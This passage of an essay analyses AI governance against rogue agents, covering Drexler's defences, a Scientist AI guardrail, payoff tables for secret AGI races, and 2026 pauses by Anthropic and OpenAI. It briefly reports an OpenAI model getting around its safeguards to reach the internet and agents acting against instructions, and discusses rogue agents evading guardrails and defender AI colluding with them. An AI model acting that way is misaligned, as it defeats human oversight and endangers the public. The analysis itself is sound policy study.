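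Defences already in place avoid this delay. A properly secured portal would have kept the agent out whether or not anybody reported it. The case therefore strengthens Drexler's argument for early preparation and weakens any plan that relies on a quick reaction.

The delay could be shorter or longer with a real rogue agent. A very damaging attack would be hard to miss, but an agent quietly collecting money and computers might cause only minor effects for months. OpenAI could tell the government what had happened, but a hostile builder would not want to, so the authorities would have to rely on the victims or on the companies that supplied the model and the computers. In the Medicare case, the government evidently had not discovered the breach itself.

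### A guardrail that does not act

One way to save time is to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI that could do this. It would try to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goals. When they published the paper, the system was only a research plan.

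Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. To use the system as a guardrail, a developer would have it estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm. If the estimate were above a chosen limit, ordinary software would block the action.

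How the guardrail handles uncertainty matters because the most likely theory may be wrong. Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. Under the first, an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. Under the second the chance is 1 percent, and under the third it is 30 percent. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent. Averaging over all three, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.07 + 0.2 + 3, or about 3.3 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the guardrail would block an action that the first system would allow.

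Drexler's plan has to prevent the defenders' own AI from colluding with the rogue agent. A guard without goals also addresses this weakness, because a system that only estimates probabilities would have no reason to take the agent's side. It is not known whether training can reliably produce such a system, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect training for greater ability to produce goals as well. Tallinn's point from 2011 also applies, since a short program that carried out Scientist AI's answers would make the guard part of an agent.

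If a builder is willing to use the guardrail, replacing a human reviewer with an automatic check that takes a second would remove much of the pressure to drop review that Branwen described. False alarms would bring some of that pressure back. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 2 percent of harmless actions, a job of 100 harmless actions would stop twice on average, and an impatient owner might raise the limit or switch the guardrail off.

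The objection, however, concerns builders who choose not to install the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues intend it partly for agents that people create despite the risks, but it can block an agent's actions only if they pass through it before taking effect. A company that rents out a model could install the guardrail without asking the customer, but it could not do this for someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on private computers.

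Those who receive an agent's requests could still use the guardrail themselves. A bank could use it to assess incoming payment requests, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order could use it to assess each order. This protects them whatever the agent's owner has installed, but the guardrail would have to assess each request without information about the plan behind it. An agent could divide its business among many suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming. Defenders could also use Scientist AI in research to predict which defences will hold, which would shorten the time needed to build them.

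How much the guardrail reduces the overall danger depends on which groups refuse it. Suppose ten groups each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a harmful agent. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If nine of them install a guardrail that cuts their risk to 0.5 percent, the overall chance falls to about 9 percent, and more than half of what remains comes from the one group that refused. But the group that refuses may well be the most reckless. If its risk is 50 percent, the overall chance is about 68 percent without any guardrails and still 52 percent after the other nine install them.

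## 2019 to 2026: Whether everyone must agree to hold back

Promises not to build general agents, like guardrails, do nothing about the people who refuse them. Ngo made this point in *Comments on CAIS*. He argued that humans are bad at coordinating, so we shouldn't rely on global coordination to keep people from building "unbounded optimisers", his term for agents with open-ended goals.

The remark comes from a passage on what technical researchers should study. If nobody can count on everyone else to hold back, someone has to work out how to make an unbounded agent safe. Ngo said he was less confident about this advice than about his other claims. The remark works as an argument against Drexler only if a services world needs everyone to hold back, which depends on the kind of coordination his model requires.

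### Three grades of coordination

Suppose twenty organisations could each build a dangerous general agent. The most demanding arrangement is universal restraint, in which all twenty choose not to. It fails if any one of them builds an agent, and the unilateralist's curse makes that likely even among well-meaning actors.

Enforcement by a coalition doesn't require everyone to agree. Fifteen of the twenty might agree to hold back, and control enough computer chips, money or military force to stop the other five. The coalition still has to find those five and be strong enough to coerce them, so it fails against a nuclear power that defies it or a group too small to notice.

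The least demanding arrangement requires no agreement. Anyone may build an agent, and those who want protection build defences that would defeat it. This fails if the defences come too late or if attacking is much easier than defending.

Ngo's charge is strongest against universal restraint. Restraint over nuclear weapons has not been universal, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. Yet only nine states have the bomb, partly because powerful countries pressured others that considered building one. That is a fair success if the world can live with nine nuclear states, but it would be a complete failure if a single bomb could end civilisation. The amount of coordination people need therefore depends on how much harm one violator can do.

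### What Drexler's report relies on

Drexler does not ask everyone to agree to hold back. In section 32 of his report, the defences, once finished, protect people "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors". He also predicts that somebody will build AGI "unless actively prevented", which assumes that some people will not restrain themselves.

Running the defences does require the agreement of a strong coalition, though not of the hostile actor. Two of his four measures are surveillance and physical enforcement. Inspectors who set limits on what an untrustworthy actor could do need to see that actor's electricity supply and factories, wherever they are. Either every government lets them in, or somebody forces the reluctant ones to.

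The defenders also need enormous resources. Drexler expects these to be available because "civilizations as a whole" will pursue goals that are useful for almost any purpose, including strategic stability. But no single decision maker acts for civilisation as a whole. The United States, China and a few large companies control most of the relevant resources, and each would prefer the others to provide them. Drexler assumes that these actors will work together, which Ngo doubts.

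Section 32.6 comes closest to filling the gap. There he asks how the perceived interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors" might align well enough to bring about outcomes that most people approve of. He offers this as a subject for further study and does not argue that it will happen. The hope is limited to actors who are both powerful and risk-averse, meaning that they give up some possible gain to avoid a chance of ruin. It does not extend to a reckless government or to a small group without much power.

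Section 34 describes two ways to make control easier. Strong capabilities could be concentrated in a few places, where a government could supervise them. Or different organisations could hold complementary capabilities, so that each depends on the others and can see some of their work. If one company had the best planning systems and another the best engineering systems, neither could build the most dangerous agent alone. Drexler does not choose between the two approaches. The second has become harder to arrange now that a single language model can do both planning and engineering.

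Ngo's charge therefore applies to the coalition that would have to build and run the defences, though it doesn't refute the services model. Drexler has to explain why rival powers would form that coalition.

### A thousand times as much to divide

Drexler (2018) gave this explanation before the report, in a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that AI could expand the world's resources so much that fighting over them would make little sense, and he developed the argument in an essay of the same name (2024). A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

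Drexler considers two states that each hold half of the world's resources. He assumes that the value of resources is logarithmic, so every doubling adds the same value. He compares growth of 50 percent with growth by a factor of 1,000. The table shows each outcome in doublings of a state's current resources.

| Total resources | Takes 50 percent | Takes 90 percent | Left with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
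| 1.5 times today's | +0.58 | +1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 times today's | +9.97 | +10.81 | +7.64 |

With modest growth, a state that takes 90 percent of the total gains more than twice as much as one that accepts half, and its rival loses 70 percent of what it had. With thousandfold growth, a state that takes 90 percent gains only about 8 percent more than one that accepts half, and its rival still ends up 200 times richer.

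Drexler concludes that greed loses most of its appeal, but by his own measure the gain from taking 90 percent instead of half is the same in both rows, at 0.85 doublings. He acknowledges this problem in a note and answers that people care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a vast windfall. That is probably true of most people, though less obviously true of governments.

Drexler wrote in 2018 that "greed brings risk", and his argument is stronger when it rests on what a greedy state could lose. Suppose that a failed attempt to take 90 percent leaves the state with only what it has today. With modest growth, the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 41 percent of the time. With thousandfold growth, it has to succeed more than 92 percent of the time, because a state that fails loses the enormous gain it would have had peacefully. If failure also means war,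 the chance of success has to be higher still.

The states have to see this before the growth happens and treat it as one decision. Drexler says a series of small decisions would be different. If resources grow by half every few years and the two states bargain again each time, they always face the first row of the table and never the second.

Drexler also concedes that abundance does little for people who want power over others. A state that expects its rival to use a larger share to dominate it will care about their relative shares, however rich it becomes. He thinks strong defences could remove this fear, but the argument from abundance was supposed to explain why states would build those defences.

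### When building in secret pays best

Drexler's May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* presents the choice facing two great powers as a table of payoffs. Each can cooperate on defence or seek domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each gets "±100?", which averages 0 if each is equally likely to win.

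The same numbers can describe two states, A and B, that have promised not to build a general agent. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A builds in secret | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 100 by building and 95 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 0 by building and −100 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get 0 when each could have had 95 if both had held back.

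Drexler writes that well-informed states that trust each other would choose to cooperate. His own numbers imply that they would not, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back can safely take the extra 5 points. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunt version of the opposing view, which its title rejects. That view holds that a country that builds AGI in secret and switches it on has already won, that its rival cannot retaliate as it could against a missile launch, and that no treaty is enforceable.

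That view assumes that the secret project will stay secret and will work. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, also from May 2025, Drexler argues that no state can be confident of either. New methods keep proving forecasts wrong about which systems will succeed, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had access to critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

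Suppose a state that holds back discovers its rival's secret project nine times out of ten and starts its own in time to make the race even. Building in secret is now worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0, or 10, to the rival, and −10 to the state that held back.

| | B holds back | B builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 95, 95 | −10, 10 |
| A builds in secret | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now does much better by holding back too. Drexler's argument for cooperation depends on changing states' payoffs from those in the earlier table to these. With his numbers, only a 5 percent chance of discovery is needed to cancel the advantage of building when the rival holds back.

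The new table still does not guarantee restraint. If A expects B to build, A does better by building, since 0 is more than −10. Each state therefore needs some confidence that the other will hold back. When discovery is 90 percent likely, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that B will. When discovery is only 50 percent likely, A needs to be more than 53 percent confident that B will. Better inspection makes cheating less attractive and reduces the trust that states need to cooperate.

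Fear of an accident could have the same effect. A comparison published in Time in 2023 imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person who sprints may drown them all, so walking slowly can be the best choice even for a selfish person. In the first table, if a secretly built agent has more than a 2.5 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −100 to its builder, holding back is better, provided the rival also holds back. However, the sprinter reasons that someone else might run anyway and would be clumsier. Likewise, a state that expects its rival to build has little to lose from taking the risk first.

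### Uncertainty that also hides the cheat

Drexler treats uncertainty as a reason to cooperate, but it also makes cooperation harder to verify, because a government unsure whether its own project is secret cannot be sure it would detect a rival's. To address this, he proposes structured transparency, the selective disclosure he described in 2024. Inspectors would confirm limits on weapons without learning everything else about them.

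Some of the tools for this do not exist yet. Drexler predicts that AI will first provide provably secure software, then trustworthy systems for selective disclosure, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers. States would have to begin cooperating before those weapons made them safe. He accepts that they may compete for some time and turn to defence late, using factories and methods developed for the race.

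A late turn is dangerous because, as Drexler warns, the loser might use extreme measures if it became clear who was winning. He mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could disable data centres over hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The uncertainty he relies on would have to last until the defences were ready.

He does not expect good will alone to make states change course. A government that sees the benefit of mutual defence could press a slower rival to accept it, mainly by pointing out where the race is heading. It would help to do this quietly, because some officials on the other side probably agree already. This seems a reasonable way to overcome ignorance or bureaucratic inertia, but it would not work on a leader who understands the offer and still prefers to dominate.

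### The people whom no treaty binds

Even if governments agreed perfectly, about eight billion other people could still act on their own. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why they might matter by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it cannot undo an invention.

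Bostrom uses "default" to describe a world with three features. States have limited means of preventing crimes before people commit them. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People have a wide range of motives, and a few wish to destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of half of the world's economic output for more than a decade.

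Bostrom distinguishes several ways this could happen, and two matter here. In one, powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first wins. The first payoff table describes such a situation, and an agreement among states could end it. In the other, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a single person or small group can cause it. Bostrom imagines that people could have made nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery, in which case a treaty between governments would not have stopped a resentful student with those materials from making one.

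The danger could grow quickly even if nobody's motives changed and every government kept its promises. To use invented figures, if one person in ten million wants to cause devastation, there are 800 such people in the world. If one in a thousand of them has the means, probably one person or none can act. If cheaper equipment and better open-weight models give the means to one in ten, 80 people can.

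Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could stabilise a world with a technology of that kind. As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI and human officers watch for forbidden activity. He recognises that a tyrant could use the same system, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build such a system now.

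Drexler reaches a similar conclusion in a note to *Coercive Cooperation*. Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it began, he writes, AI could "monitor gene synthesis everywhere" and intervene before anyone made the organism. He admits that this suggests dystopian prospects. It would also need governments to cooperate, because a country that refused monitors would become the obvious place to make the organism. Agreement among states may therefore be necessary to stop small groups, though it is not enough on its own.

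A general agent is not necessarily a black ball. Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb works whatever other people own, but one person's agent would have to contend with everyone else's AI services. If those services can contain it, ordinary policing could deal with 80 reckless builders. Otherwise, even one builder is too many, and the coalition would have to watch everyone who owns enough computers.

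### Six weeks, or two to three days

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes the problem much as the first payoff table does. It says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

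In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. He said the steps need not come strictly in that order. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of data. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the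 internet.

The post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of a lead that size.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay achieves far less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models could keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the next training run would start later but benefit from them.

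Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and he proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. These waits would slow AI's contribution to AI research, so each one would delay all the progress that follows. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from one model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

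In September Amodei had hoped that a slowdown might gain "an extra year or two". If a 60-day wait for every new model gains 126 days, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days, assuming longer waits gain as much per day. In Gould and Bostock's results they gain slightly less per day, so the wait would have to be longer.

The delay shows that a leading company will make some sacrifice to hold back without a promise from its rivals. The estimate of 2 to 3 days makes this less impressive, since it suggests that both the sacrifice and the benefit were small. One commenter on the post about the delay wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on other work anyway. Another doubted that a company would mislead people in so public a statement when its staff could expose it. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which is right, including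 rivals deciding whether to slow down too.

### Why a careful company keeps going

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the delay, put the reasoning in numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but three companies can each believe that they are the careful one, and all three then continue for the sake of safety. If going slowly together would give a 90 percent chance, all three would prefer that, but none could bring it about alone.

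Lifland reaches a different conclusion than Amodei. He believes that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and therefore an international agreement. He would have America pause AI research on its own as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

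### A ban that is not law and a promise that may be illegal

A law could enforce restraint instead of relying on trust, at least within one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. By early December it had not become law. In November, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

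Drexler wrote in 2019 that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, but a ban has to draw one. A broad ban would forbid coding agents that millions of people use, while a narrow one would let developers build systems just short of what it prohibits. Even a perfectly drafted American law would not bind a Chinese company. On Amodei's figures, the United States could stop for six to twelve months before Chinese models caught up. So far the bill shows that some legislators want to compel restraint, but nobody has to plan around it yet.

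Companies that try to coordinate without a law can be sued for it. *"All Together Now" in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the evening of 12 September, the day Amodei published the first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs regard the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement among competitors.

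Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint promise to release weaker models looks much like such an agreement. The suit is only an allegation, and several chief executives can hold the same opinion without having made a deal. But it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that coordination needs. A company is free to delay its own training, but the second payoff table depends on companies promising to wait if others do, and such promises are legally risky.

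Amodei had anticipated this, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that sets the same waiting period for every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement.

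### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The best case for measures like Anthropic's is what they might make possible later. Drexler recommends starting with work that rivals would want anyway, such as verification methods and safety standards. In his 2018 talk, he imagined officials and scholars drafting agreements long before governments took them seriously, so that the drafts would be ready when events gave the world "a hard shove".

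Some of this has begun. Evaluators with an employee's access to a company can report a secret training run, which raises the chance of discovery that the second payoff table depends on. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Lifland thinks that even the 14-day wait is useful practice. A company that has done research under a waiting period knows the rule's drawbacks and how people might evade it, and legislators can learn from that.

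Amodei also describes how one company's example can spread. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies often become more interested in the practice, though he is describing his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks the best current practice is still far from adequate. He adds that a company that leads in order to set an example also speeds up the race.

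The order of events in 2026 gives the hopeful view some support. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that Anthropic's conditions for a pause were that the leading laboratories take part and that they have a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for the article, thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued, a day before Anthropic published its proposal, that democratic governments must set the rules, not companies acting alone. The employees' statement followed in July. By early September both companies had paused some training, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the statement.

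The pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' agents had acted against instructions, and those incidents may have mattered more than the statement. One commentator hoped that the next pause would come before an accident, and Anthropic's delay in November did. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Parekh wrote in mid-September that the US and Chinese governments had declined to join in, but by the end of November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

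A hotline does not oblige anyone to slow down, and the companies that have paused were already among the most worried. Their example gives someone building an agent in secret no reason to stop, and could affect that person only indirectly, if the evaluators, waiting periods and hotlines grow into a system that can find a secret project and shut it down. Such enforcement by a coalition, which Drexler's defences need in any case, would not require the consent of everyone who might build an agent, but it would require the United States and China to agree on much more than they have so far.
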